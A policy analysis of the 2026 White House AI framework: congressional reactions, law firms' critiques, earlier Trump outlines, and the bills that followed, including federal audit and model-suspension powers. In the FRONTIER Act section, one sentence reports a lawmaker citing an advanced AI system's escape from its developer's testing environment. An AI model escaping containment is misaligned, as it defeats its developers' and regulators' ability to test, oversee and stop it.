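Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a pro-business Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, called the framework a "half-measure". He liked its direction on child safety and energy costs, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026). He did not reject preemption, but said it makes sense only if federal law "effectively replaces what states have built" with a comprehensive standard, and that voluntary standards would not be enough. This amounts to a counteroffer, though one that would be hard to accept for a White House that wanted light federal regulation.

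Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat on Jordan's AI subcommittee, defended the states more directly. In Axios' *The U.S. Constitution should protect state-level AI regulation, Rep. Ross says* (2026), she argues that the Constitution reserves much power to the states in areas such as public safety, which AI affects through deepfakes, election interference and its use in mental health care. This is a weak legal objection, given Congress's power over interstate commerce. She makes a better political point by citing Utah and Alabama, both Republican states, as evidence of how much the states agree on regulating AI.

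Bregman and Mendelsohn pair Ross with Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, as lawmakers who resisted broad preemption after the framework came out. Their only source for Hawley is a press release about his bill to protect children from chatbots. But Hawley had welcomed the framework at the March conference where Kratsios spoke, so he was closer to a conditional supporter, though a demanding one. He wanted Congress to keep state child-safety laws and stop data centers from raising electricity rates.

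Hawley also wanted to go further on child safety than some of his Republican colleagues. That week a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican in the House, said the verdict was not the "bombshell" that people thought. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) presents the exchange as evidence that Republicans were less united than they looked. Cammack supported preemption too, so she and Hawley could both have welcomed the framework and then voted differently on a bill.

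Reason, which generally liked the framework, doubted on the first day that Johnson would get his bipartisan law. It noted that House Democrats had denounced Trump's earlier AI Action Plan and Senate Democrats had opposed the moratorium, and concluded that Johnson's statement "may be more aspirational than realistic." It was right about preemption but too pessimistic about child safety, where Guthrie later reached an agreement with the committee's senior Democrat, partly by protecting more state laws.

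### The stall in April

The effort stalled within weeks of the endorsement. In April, Politico's *Trump’s partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026) described a "frosty reception" among lawmakers, including several Democrats who sympathized with technology companies' complaints about state laws. They dismissed the plan as a partisan play that ignored Democratic concerns and let the industry avoid accountability. Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat with close ties to the industry, said the debate had "become rapidly partisan" and was considering working on something else. His reaction was a worse sign for the White House than Blumenthal's because a deal would have needed Democrats like him.

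Publicly, Democrats had been offered the framework itself, with its requests on child safety, electricity costs, free speech and creators' rights. On the day of release, Chilson told the Associated Press that it covered nearly every sticking point that might stop an AI bill, and he saw it as "an attempt to build a larger tent" (Kim and O'Brien, 2026, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*). Democrats, however, gave reporters a long list of omissions. *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (2026), a newsletter item from late March, reports that these included labor, privacy, transparency, consumers' right to seek redress and a serious role for the states.

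Democratic leaders had received very little privately. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, told Politico that nobody had shown him any proposals and that he had not spoken to the White House about the framework. Cantwell had met Kratsios several weeks before the framework's release, but she described the talks as still "at that conceptual level". Scalise confirmed that "We're working right now amongst Republicans". He added that Democrats knew what was going on, and asked why they would want China to win if they stayed out.

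The leaders had promised to work with Democrats, but they appeared to have barely started. Gottheimer blamed them for not renewing the bipartisan AI task force, which Johnson and Jeffries had launched in the previous Congress. Obernolte, who called the framework "very helpful", also wished his leaders had created a bipartisan panel. "We're going to need 60 votes in the Senate no matter what we do," he said, and he warned that time was running out. A White House official said that conversations with legislators remained productive.

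More courtesy from Republicans might not have won Democratic support. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the AI commission with Gottheimer, called a number of the framework's provisions good but said he could not support preemption "without federal standards". Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to win at least one chamber in November and could then negotiate from a stronger position. The March newsletter reported that Lieu favored waiting. Republicans therefore had to offer Democrats a better deal in April than Democrats hoped to get in 2027.

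### What the leaders did next

In March Johnson said that "Inaction is unacceptable", but by 3 June he was "very optimistic" about a framework that Obernolte was leading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026). Obernolte released it the next day as a bipartisan draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Johnson's support did not make the House draft the White House's choice. Four days after its release, Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a preemption package with Senator Blackburn instead.

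St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that by mid-September nobody expected a vote on AI regulation soon, although the House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from data center costs. On 29 September, Johnson joined Trump and the heads of several AI companies for lunch at the White House. Afterwards he said that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate. He did not commit to any legislation and spoke instead about the industry's own statement of principles (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

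The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the Commerce Department and a new safety board, and that federal standards for advanced AI "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He was now insisting that federal standards include preemption, which Lieu had refused in April to accept without such standards.

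## Lawyers' objection that the framework commits no one

Lawmakers complained about what the framework left out. Many of the lawyers who explained it to companies in March had a more basic objection, that it does not commit anyone to anything. The week after the framework came out, the technology trade publisher TechTarget summarized this objection in the headline *U.S. federal AI framework deemed aspirational, noncommittal*.

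### Who called it noncommittal

The word "aspirational" appears only in the headline, and nobody TechTarget quotes uses it. "Noncommittal" paraphrases a LinkedIn post by Michael Leone, an industry analyst, not a lawyer, who works at Omdia, a division of TechTarget's company. Leone joked that the framework "feels like someone on the team prompted ChatGPT" for a text that commits to nothing. But he called preemption "real progress" because he thought fifty compliance regimes were "never going to scale".

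Tyler Thompson, the Reed Smith partner in the TechTarget article, doubted that Congress would pass a unified federal law that limits the states. He said that "the practical odds of getting there are extremely low" and named preemption as probably the biggest obstacle. In his view, 70% to 80% of the framework depends on congressional action. He was more hopeful about smaller measures, such as protecting children and monitoring data centers' energy use. His firm's own post (Reed Smith, 2026) gives no odds and treats the framework as a sign that Washington prefers light regulation.

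TechTarget also wrongly calls the framework an executive order. Baker McKenzie's *White House Outlines AI Legislative Agenda with National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) explains that it is neither an order nor a draft bill. The TechTarget writer seems to have mixed up the framework with Trump's December order, because the article describes federal agencies reviewing state laws and issuing guidance, which are tasks from that order. The mix-up might also explain Thompson's percentage. Agencies can carry out much of an executive order on their own, but the White House addressed all of the framework's recommendations to Congress, so the figure should be 100%.

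### What client alerts are for

Most of the other legal commentary came in client alerts. The State Bar of Michigan's *In-House Counsel Prefer Client Alerts for Information* describes these as mass emails about a new legal topic, which a firm sends to companies' in-house lawyers so that they stay up to date and remember the firm when they need help. In a 2017 survey that the bar cites, 87% of in-house lawyers counted alerts among the most valuable things law firms publish.

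An in-house lawyer reading a law firm's alert first wants to know whether the company has to do anything. If the company were advised to stop preparing for Colorado's AI law because the White House wants Congress to override such laws, and Congress then did nothing, the company could face penalties. The firms therefore stress that the framework has no legal force and tell clients to keep complying with state law. This advice is sensible, but it does not answer Chilson, who was writing about the framework's influence on members of Congress.

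Law firms' marketing purpose encourages them to stress the framework's importance, since few companies will call a lawyer about a document that does not matter. On the day of release, Parker Poe's *White House Outlines AI Policy Agenda in New National Framework* (2026) called the recommendations "short but consequential". In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Jenner & Block alert labelled "Attorney Advertising", Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) call the framework a "legislative wish list" but also give it "significant weight as a signal". They advise companies to consider engaging with members of Congress and their staff, a service many law firms sell.

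Firms also write alerts quickly, which sometimes leads to mistakes. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), published four days after the framework, lists national security among the subjects that the White House did not address, but a few paragraphs later it describes the White House's recommendation on national security agencies.

Between them, the firms object that the framework has no legal force, that it lacks detail and leaves conflicts unresolved, and that Congress is unlikely to pass it.

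### No legal force

Supporters of the term-sheet reading can concede, as Chilson does, that the framework has no legal force on its own. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) calls it "not self-executing", and the same is true of every recommendation a president sends to Congress, including those that later become law.

Some of the lawyers who make this point also describe the framework much as Chilson does. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) calls it a congressional "ask" and predicts that people will cite it when they organize draft bills. Morgan Lewis thinks the framework changes how companies should plan, because they now have to consider whether Congress might narrow or replace the state rules they are spending money to follow.

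At least one group used the framework within three weeks. Kraus reports that NetChoice, which signed the March coalition letter, cited the White House's warning about open-ended liability when it opposed an AI bill in Tennessee. The warning was written for Congress and had no authority over Tennessee's legislators, but a lobbyist could still quote it to them.

Proskauer (2026) suggests that the framework may also discourage states from passing broad AI laws while they wait for the federal government to act. The firm's evidence is thin. It mentions a Florida bill that stalled, but bills stall for many reasons. It also cites California as a state that ignored the framework, because its governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order tightening safeguards on the state's own AI purchases. But the White House wanted states to keep control over their purchases, so Newsom was not defying it.

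Goodwin and McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) argue from the framework's lack of legal force that the administration, by asking Congress for preemption, implicitly admits it cannot achieve preemption through executive power alone. If they are right, the White House used the framework to ask for a deal and in doing so revealed how badly it needed one, which a negotiator would normally hide.

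### Missing detail and unresolved conflicts

The complaint about missing detail is easier to answer than the complaint about unresolved conflicts. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the White House proposed no legislative language and did not say any would follow. Chilson can accept this, because business term sheets also leave drafting for later. He would have more trouble with McGuireWoods' point that the White House proposed no penalties, compliance mechanisms or oversight structures. A company deciding whether it could live with mandatory age checks would want to know whether breaking the rule would cost it a thousand dollars or a million.

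Unresolved conflicts are a more serious fault, because parties use a term sheet to settle the main issues in a deal. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the proposals "do not resolve, or sometimes even acknowledge," the interests they set against each other. For example, Cooper and colleagues are unsure that companies can build data centers faster without raising household electricity bills, and the White House does not say who should pay if bills rise.

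Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, supports the framework but pointed out another conflict. In April, on Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House AI Framework* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Ballard Spahr, he warned that age checks and unclear liability rules favor large companies, which already have compliance and legal teams. The White House wants to give small businesses grants to use AI, yet a small business that builds a chatbot for teenagers would have to check ages just as Google does. The requirement that checks be "commercially reasonable" might let the small business do less, but the White House did not say so.

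Lawyers' disagreement about Senator Blackburn's draft bill is perhaps the best evidence that the framework is vague. Morgan Lewis calls the draft the clearest example of how Congress could turn the framework into a statute. Proskauer says that legislation based on the framework would presumably look something like the draft, although the firm notes several differences. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, said on a podcast that the draft and the framework were at opposite ends of the spectrum. If specialists can't agree on whether a 291-page bill carries out the framework or contradicts it, a committee lawyer would struggle to tell as well.

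### Counting the requests

Chilson answers that the framework is "substantive because it is specific". The White House makes its recommendations in 27 main bullets, a total that DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) also gives. Their wording shows how many are requests for Congress to act, how many are requests only to consider or study a step, and how many are requests to leave something alone.

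| Section | Do something | Consider or study | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Communities | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Intellectual property | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Free speech | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Workforce | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Preemption | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **19** | **3** | **5** |

A few bullets could go in another column. Only two contain the words "should consider", as Kraus notes, and the third in their column would have Congress monitor copyright cases and evaluate whether it needs to do more. The bullet against a new AI regulator is partly a request to act, because it also calls for Congress to support AI through existing agencies. Counting the six sub-bullets under preemption, which list what states should keep and lose, would raise the totals to 22, 3 and 8, with nearly the same proportions.

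On wording alone, Leone was wrong that the White House committed to nothing, since it tells Congress to act in about seven in ten bullets. The count doesn't support Bullock's description of the recommendations as "mostly" negative either. But some of the bullets that tell Congress to act are vague about what it should do. In the first bullet, the White House asks Congress to "build on" the administration's child-safety record, including the Take It Down Act, though Kraus points out that it names no action. Kraus is also unsure what it would mean to "augment" law enforcement against scams. Nearly any sandbox bill would satisfy the sandbox recommendation, which Leone complained doesn't mention testing standards or criteria for passing and failing.

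Some of the 19 requests are more useful to a drafter. The bullet on parental controls lists the settings that parents should be able to manage. The electricity bullet sets a goal that people could check, which is to keep data centers from raising household bills. But the only figure in the White House's recommendations is the "fifty" discordant state standards it wants to avoid. It proposes no dollar amounts, deadlines or penalties, and it does not define a minor by age.

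The clearest instructions are among the five that ask Congress not to act. A committee lawyer can tell immediately, for example, whether a bill creates a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Bullock's complaint therefore has some force despite the count. Many of the requests to act concern things that few people oppose, such as help for small businesses and technical skill in national security agencies, which Davis Wright Tremaine expects to be uncontroversial. Preemption is the main exception. On the contested issues of regulators, liability and copyright, the White House mostly told Congress what not to do.

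### The copyright bullets

According to Cooper and colleagues, the framework was the first official government publication to state the administration's view that training AI models on copyrighted material is lawful. But the bullet that states this view also leaves the question to the courts. Leone called these mixed signals, and Davis Wright Tremaine says the White House "largely punt[s]" the question.

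The two positions are compatible, though, because people who expect to win in court have good reason to keep Congress out. Kraus thinks the White House expects the courts to treat AI developers better than any law Congress could realistically pass, even if some rulings go against them. On the podcast, Stout gave a less partisan reason for Congress to wait. Trials produce detailed records of how companies train their models, which Congress could use later. He admitted that waiting leaves everyone uncertain but preferred that to a statute that does not fit the technology.

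The request also rules out particular bills. Blackburn's draft would amend the Copyright Act so that copying protected works to train AI without permission is not fair use, as Proskauer explains. A committee following the White House would have to delete that provision and also turn down a bill declaring that training is fair use, which AI companies would welcome. Kraus suggests that the administration's refusal to approve training by law may be the biggest threat to the industry in the framework. On this point the White House gave Congress a clear instruction, which would deny both copyright owners and AI companies a law in their favor.

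The next two bullets, on collective bargaining and digital replicas, are weaker because the White House only asks Congress to consider each idea. Congress could hold one hearing on each, drop both, and still have complied with the request.

The last copyright bullet matters most once the courts have ruled. In it, the White House asks Congress to watch the cases and evaluate whether it needs to act to "fill potential gaps or provide additional protections for content creators". Both developers and novelists could quote the bullet if an appeals court held that a company infringed copyright by training a model on novels without permission. Developers would ask Congress to fill a gap by letting them train without thousands of separate licenses, and novelists would answer that the court had protected them and left no gap to fill.

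Kraus suspects that "fill potential gaps" may be a euphemism for weakening creators' bargaining position. The word "or" supports him somewhat, since it implies that filling gaps is different from protecting creators, but the phrase could just as well refer to technical problems nobody has noticed yet. So the White House took a firm position for as long as the courts are undecided and left itself free to support either side afterwards.

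### Forecasts of failure

Several of the lawyers expected Congress not to act. Davis Wright Tremaine called the chance of near-term adoption "remote", partly because 2026 was an election year. ZwillGen thought broad preemption might be the least achievable part of the package. Goodwin left the framework's political prospects open. Journalists were also doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described "long odds" for a federal standard that year. Even Michael Kratsios, who helped write the framework, admitted in *The bull and bear cases for AI framework*, "We have a big challenge ahead of us."

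Bullock told companies to spend "$0" preparing for the framework, because it would not pass. He doubted that it could win even 30 Republican senators, let alone the seven Democrats it would need. He regretted this, because he wanted a serious deal that exchanged some preemption for some federal AI policy. He thought the White House was not really trying to pass a law, because its offer was so far from what Democrats could accept.

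Stout answered him with Chilson's article. Stout agreed that Congress would probably pass little before the midterms, and he saw no path to a moratorium on state laws in the foreseeable future. But he saw the White House's recommendations as terms that lawmakers could add to separate bills on child safety, permitting or fraud when they had the chance, not necessarily as a request for one large bill. An extreme opening offer does not refute that view, since negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get, but it makes the view harder to test because Stout could count almost any partial success in its favor.

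Davis Wright Tremaine's forecast is the more useful one because it covers "even any of its specific proposals". If Congress enacted one or two of them soon, the firm would be wrong and Stout would be right. If it passed none, Bullock and the firm would be right about the votes, but that would not show that the framework lacked content, since Congress rejects plenty of detailed bills.

Several lawyers also distinguished between broad and narrow preemption. Bullock said Congress had never responded to a new technology by overriding all state laws about it. With the internet, it passed narrow measures such as the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which blocked certain state taxes on online commerce and left many other state internet laws in force. ZwillGen also considered preemption on single issues plausible. Proskauer saw clearer bipartisan support for narrow measures on child protection, deepfakes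 and digital replicas. These views fit Stout's version of the term sheet better than the uniform national standard the White House asked for.

### Two earlier outlines from Trump's first term

Trump had sent Congress short outlines before. On 27 September 2017 his administration and Republican congressional leaders released the White House's *Unified Framework for Fixing Our Broken Tax Code* (2017). Lawyers criticized it in similar terms. Morrison & Foerster's *Trump Administration Officials And Congressional Leaders Release "Unified Framework" For Tax Reform* (2017), also a client alert, called it "an aspirational outline" and "lacking in substantive detail". Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Reform Framework* (2017) found that too many details were missing to determine most of the plan's effects.

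Trump signed the tax law on 22 December 2017, less than three months later. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)* (2018) shows that some of the framework's terms survived unchanged, including standard deductions of $12,000 for single people and $24,000 for married couples. Others changed in negotiation. The administration had asked for a 15% corporate tax rate in an April outline and agreed to 20% in the framework, and the Heritage Foundation's *Analysis of the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* gives the final rate as 21%. The framework would have reduced seven income tax brackets to three, but Congress kept seven. This roughly fits Chilson's comparison, since the tax framework set the direction and the committees filled in the terms, changing some of them.

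The tax framework had two advantages that the AI framework lacked. The leaders of both chambers and the chairs of the tax-writing committees, who would write the bill, had agreed to it before its release. Republicans could also use budget reconciliation, and the Senate passed the final bill by 51 votes to 48. The same outline would probably have failed if the bill had needed 60 votes.

The immigration framework that the White House (2018) published on 25 January 2018 did need 60 votes. Like the AI framework, it proposed an exchange. About 1.8 million people who came to the country illegally as children would get a path to citizenship over 10 to 12 years. In return, Congress would provide $25 billion for a border wall and other security, limit the relatives whom immigrants could sponsor, and end the visa lottery. BPC Action's *White House Framework on Immigration* (2018) said that, without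 more detail, it was hard to tell how Congress would implement the proposals. The Migration Policy Institute warned that the plan "may be dead on arrival".

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, turned the framework into a bill, and on 15 February the Senate rejected it by 60 votes to 39. It got the fewest votes in favor of the four proposals considered that day, according to The Hill's *Senate rejects Trump immigration plan*. The Associated Press' *Senate rejects Trump immigration measure* (2018) reports that a bipartisan plan got 54 votes, six fewer than it needed. That plan also offered 1.8 million people a chance at citizenship and $25 billion for the wall, so it met two of Trump's main terms. But Trump threatened to veto it and insisted he would sign only his own plan, according to WNYC's *Senate Fails To Advance Any Immigration Proposals* (2018).

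Critics called both outlines short on detail, but only one failed, so a lack of detail was not enough to stop a law. Both outlines also contained far more figures than the AI framework, yet the immigration bill still failed. The vote threshold and Trump's willingness to bargain better explain the different outcomes.

One success and one failure are too few to estimate how often such outlines become law. Both cases and their outcomes are well known, and a different pair could as easily have produced two successes or two failures. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a full list of short presidential outlines, including the forgotten ones, and a rule for how much of an outline Congress must enact to count as a success. Even if these two cases had been drawn at random from such a list, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 99%.

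The cases are more useful for showing what to look for in 2026. The AI framework needed 60 Senate votes, as the immigration plan did, and the White House wrote it without first reaching a deal with the leaders of both chambers. But in 2018 the White House called its border security measures "the minimum tools necessary", and Trump refused to sign anything else. In March 2026 it insisted that AI rules be uniform across the country, but it did not call its other terms a minimum or threaten to veto a bill that changed them.

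## What Congress drafted after the framework

The bills that appeared after March can help test Chilson's claim that the framework could shape what Congress writes. A resemblance between a bill and the framework proves little by itself, because the White House had picked subjects on which members already had bills. A term that nobody in Congress had proposed before 20 March would be better evidence, as would a sponsor crediting the White House with a term in a bill. According to Proskauer, the administration called on Congress to turn the framework into law by the end of the year.

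### Senator Blackburn's draft and the GUARDRAILS Act

Marsha Blackburn published her discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the framework, so she was not carrying out the White House's recommendations. Despite its title, the draft conflicts with the framework on fair use and liability. It would settle the fair use question against AI companies, put a duty of care on chatbot developers, and let individuals sue.

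Blackburn's draft would also end Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The White House did not ask for that, and its clause on third parties would give AI developers a similar protection against state penalties for what other people do with their models.

The part of her draft closest to Trump's policy came from outside the framework. It would let federal agencies buy only AI models that follow "unbiased artificial intelligence principles", which include truthfulness and ideological neutrality. MeriTalk connects this rule to an executive order Trump signed in July 2025 and a directive the White House budget office issued that December. The rule conflicts somewhat with the framework's free speech section, in which the White House asks Congress to stop officials from pressing AI companies over content. A government may choose what it buys, but a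 company that sells the same model to everyone might change it for all its customers to keep a federal contract.

By contrast, the GUARDRAILS Act, from Don Beyer of Virginia and several other House Democrats, would repeal Trump's December order against state AI laws. The White House therefore faced a Republican senator who wanted heavier federal duties than it did and Democrats who rejected its main request.

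### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with four titles, covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation.

The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. It defines development, which the framework left undefined, as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". A state could not tell a company how to test a model before release, but it could still regulate what a released chatbot says to a teenager. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and laws of general applicability would stay in force.

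Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists some of the state laws that Trahan's office said the draft would preempt. They include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks in AI content. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

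In return, the federal government would take over much of what those states had begun to require:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined with the same thresholds as in California's law.
- The same companies would hire a licensed outside auditor, which would check twice a year whether they complied with the law and whether their plans were adequate.
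- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.
- Employees and contractors who reported violations would have protection against retaliation.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and receive their reports. Congress would authorize $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 through 2029. A company that broke the safety or audit rules could owe up to $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

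The disclosure and audit duties would also expire after three years, along with CAISI's authority. If Congress did nothing, companies would no longer face the federal audits but would again be subject to the state laws. They would have a reason to ask for renewal, and members of Congress could attach conditions to it. In January, Americans for Prosperity and its allies had asked for a time limit on preemption, though they hoped for lighter rules than these.

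### The June draft and the framework compared

The table compares the White House's main requests with the draft, as DLA Piper, Roll Call and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describe it.

| White House request | June draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bar states from regulating AI development | Bars it for three years | Narrowed |
| Stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI | Leaves state laws on use and deployment in force | Absent |
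| Stop states from penalizing developers for third parties' conduct | No matching clause | Absent |
| Keep state laws of general applicability | Keeps them | Adopted |
| Create no new federal rulemaking body | Puts an existing center into statute and lets it license auditors | Arguably contrary |
| Give national security agencies the skill to understand frontier models | Gives the Commerce Department that job | Adopted in another form |
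| Ban federal pressure over AI content and provide redress | Orders a study of the subject | Narrowed |
| Require age checks and safety features for minors | No matching title | Absent |
| Keep data centers from raising household electricity bills | Promotes efficient cooling of data centers | Absent |
| Leave fair use to the courts | No copyright title | Adopted by silence |
| Consider collective licensing and a right over digital replicas | No matching title | Absent |
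| Create regulatory sandboxes | Creates a public–private research testbed | Absent |
| Act against AI-enabled scams | Sets penalties for some AI-aided financial crimes | Adopted |
| Support AI training and study effects on jobs | Funds education and creates a research hub | Adopted |

The June draft covers neither electricity bills nor child safety, an important omission because Michael Kratsios had described these as the new federal policy that would make preemption acceptable. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a different exchange, in which states would stop regulating how companies build models because the federal government would start. The White House had asked for states to stop but had proposed almost no federal regulation to replace theirs.

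Mandatory audits are also hard to call "minimally burdensome", the White House's phrase for the national standard it wanted. A defender could answer that the audits would burden only a few very large companies. The framework does not rule out that answer, because the White House never said how to measure the burden.

### Objections from both parties

DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Ted Lieu, one of its co-chairs, had sponsored two of the bills that Obernolte and Trahan incorporated into the draft. In April he had said that he could not support preemption "without federal standards", and the draft did include some. Perhaps he and his colleagues thought three years of standards were too little, or expected a better deal after the November elections.

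Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. Under a ceiling, unlike a floor, states cannot add to the federal rules. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Carson's description is accurate for AI development, but he overlooks how much states could still do about a model after its release.

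Bullock, who had told companies in March to spend nothing preparing for the White House's framework, took the June draft more seriously. He judged it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall as written. One reason to agree with him is that the preemption applies to the development of any AI model, while the main safety duties apply only to frontier developers. A state rule on how a company tests a small medical model before release could therefore be preempted with no federal rule to replace it.

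NetChoice, which had signed the coalition letter with Chilson in March, generally supported the effort and liked the provisions on education and work. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that could expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, even though industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it.

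Republicans did not unite behind the draft either. *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a gap between Obernolte's approach and Brett Guthrie's "laser focus" on preemption. Guthrie chaired the committee that would have to take up most of the draft. The draft would have left state rules on chatbots, hiring software and pricing algorithms largely alone, so it offered him much less preemption than the White House had requested.

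### Where the June draft's terms came from

State laws, the White House's most disputed target, supplied much of the text of the leading House bill, including most of its frontier provisions. DLA Piper says the sections on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers "borrow heavily" from the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that of the three only Illinois requires outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum lists changes the drafters made, including a different penalty structure and a new definition of a critical safety incident.

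Other provisions that appear to match the framework have older sources in Congress. The penalties for AI-aided fraud come from Lieu's AI Fraud Deterrence Act, and the education grants come partly from two Republican bills, all introduced in 2025. DLA Piper names about a dozen bipartisan bills that the sponsors incorporated into the draft. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supported the draft, said it built on the House's bipartisan AI task force.

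The White House's influence is most plausible in the distinction between developing AI and using it. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped most state regulation of AI. In March the White House singled out development as something states should not regulate at all, and the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June would preempt state regulation of development and almost nothing else. Obernolte called the framework "very helpful" in April.

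But a Democrat who was willing to give up some state laws and wanted to keep consumer protections might have drawn the same line without reading the framework. Roll Call calls the draft "long-expected" and notes that its preemption provision had already brought Trahan significant criticism. None of the six sponsors mentions the White House in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the framework had no influence, since three of the six were Democrats who would have gained little by crediting Trump.

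Events in the spring probably affected the draft's timing and priorities more than its wording. It came out two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and two days after Trump's order on voluntary testing. By then, a frontier safety bill was easier to defend to Republicans than it would have been in March.

### The White House's own package

Meanwhile, the White House tried to trade child safety measures directly for preemption of state AI laws in talks with Blackburn, which began to attract attention in June. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* lists the bills likely to be part of the deal: KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages.

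This is better evidence for the term-sheet reading than anything in the Great American AI Act, because one party was offering popular protections in exchange for preemption, much as Chilson described. Blackburn was also a plausible partner, because she had led the vote against the moratorium over its lack of federal protections for children. But she had set that condition nine months before the framework, and in March John Thune had proposed pairing KOSA with preemption. The White House may have been accepting terms that senators had already set.

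Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in late June that lawmakers, advocates and administration officials with "very different priorities" were resisting the package. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee were also trying to add their own online safety measures to the annual defense bill. If they succeeded, senators who cared mainly about those measures could get them without accepting preemption.

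Trump reportedly met Ted Cruz, Blackburn and other Senate Republicans on 20 July to discuss an AI package that included the Senate's version of KOSA. In *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Duball (2026) counted only 33 remaining working days shared by the two chambers that year. Four of the nine months the White House gave Congress had passed without a published bill that both the White House and the Senate leaders supported.

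### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says they developed the bill as part of the Great American AI Act. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and advocates with improving the first draft. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system's escape that week from its developer's testing environment.

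The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer must meet both thresholds, so one that spends billions on training but has almost no revenue would not count as large.

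The bill would require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. Very large developers would also need a licensed organization to assess whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions count as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $5 billion, so it could pass if its developer showed $6 billion in anticipated benefits. The definition sets no maximum probability of disaster, and a regulator would have to trust both estimates.

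#### Power to stop a model

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. Within ten days of the order, the developer could ask for a hearing before the department.

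A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before that, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a company might have to withdraw a model for over six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the withdrawal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

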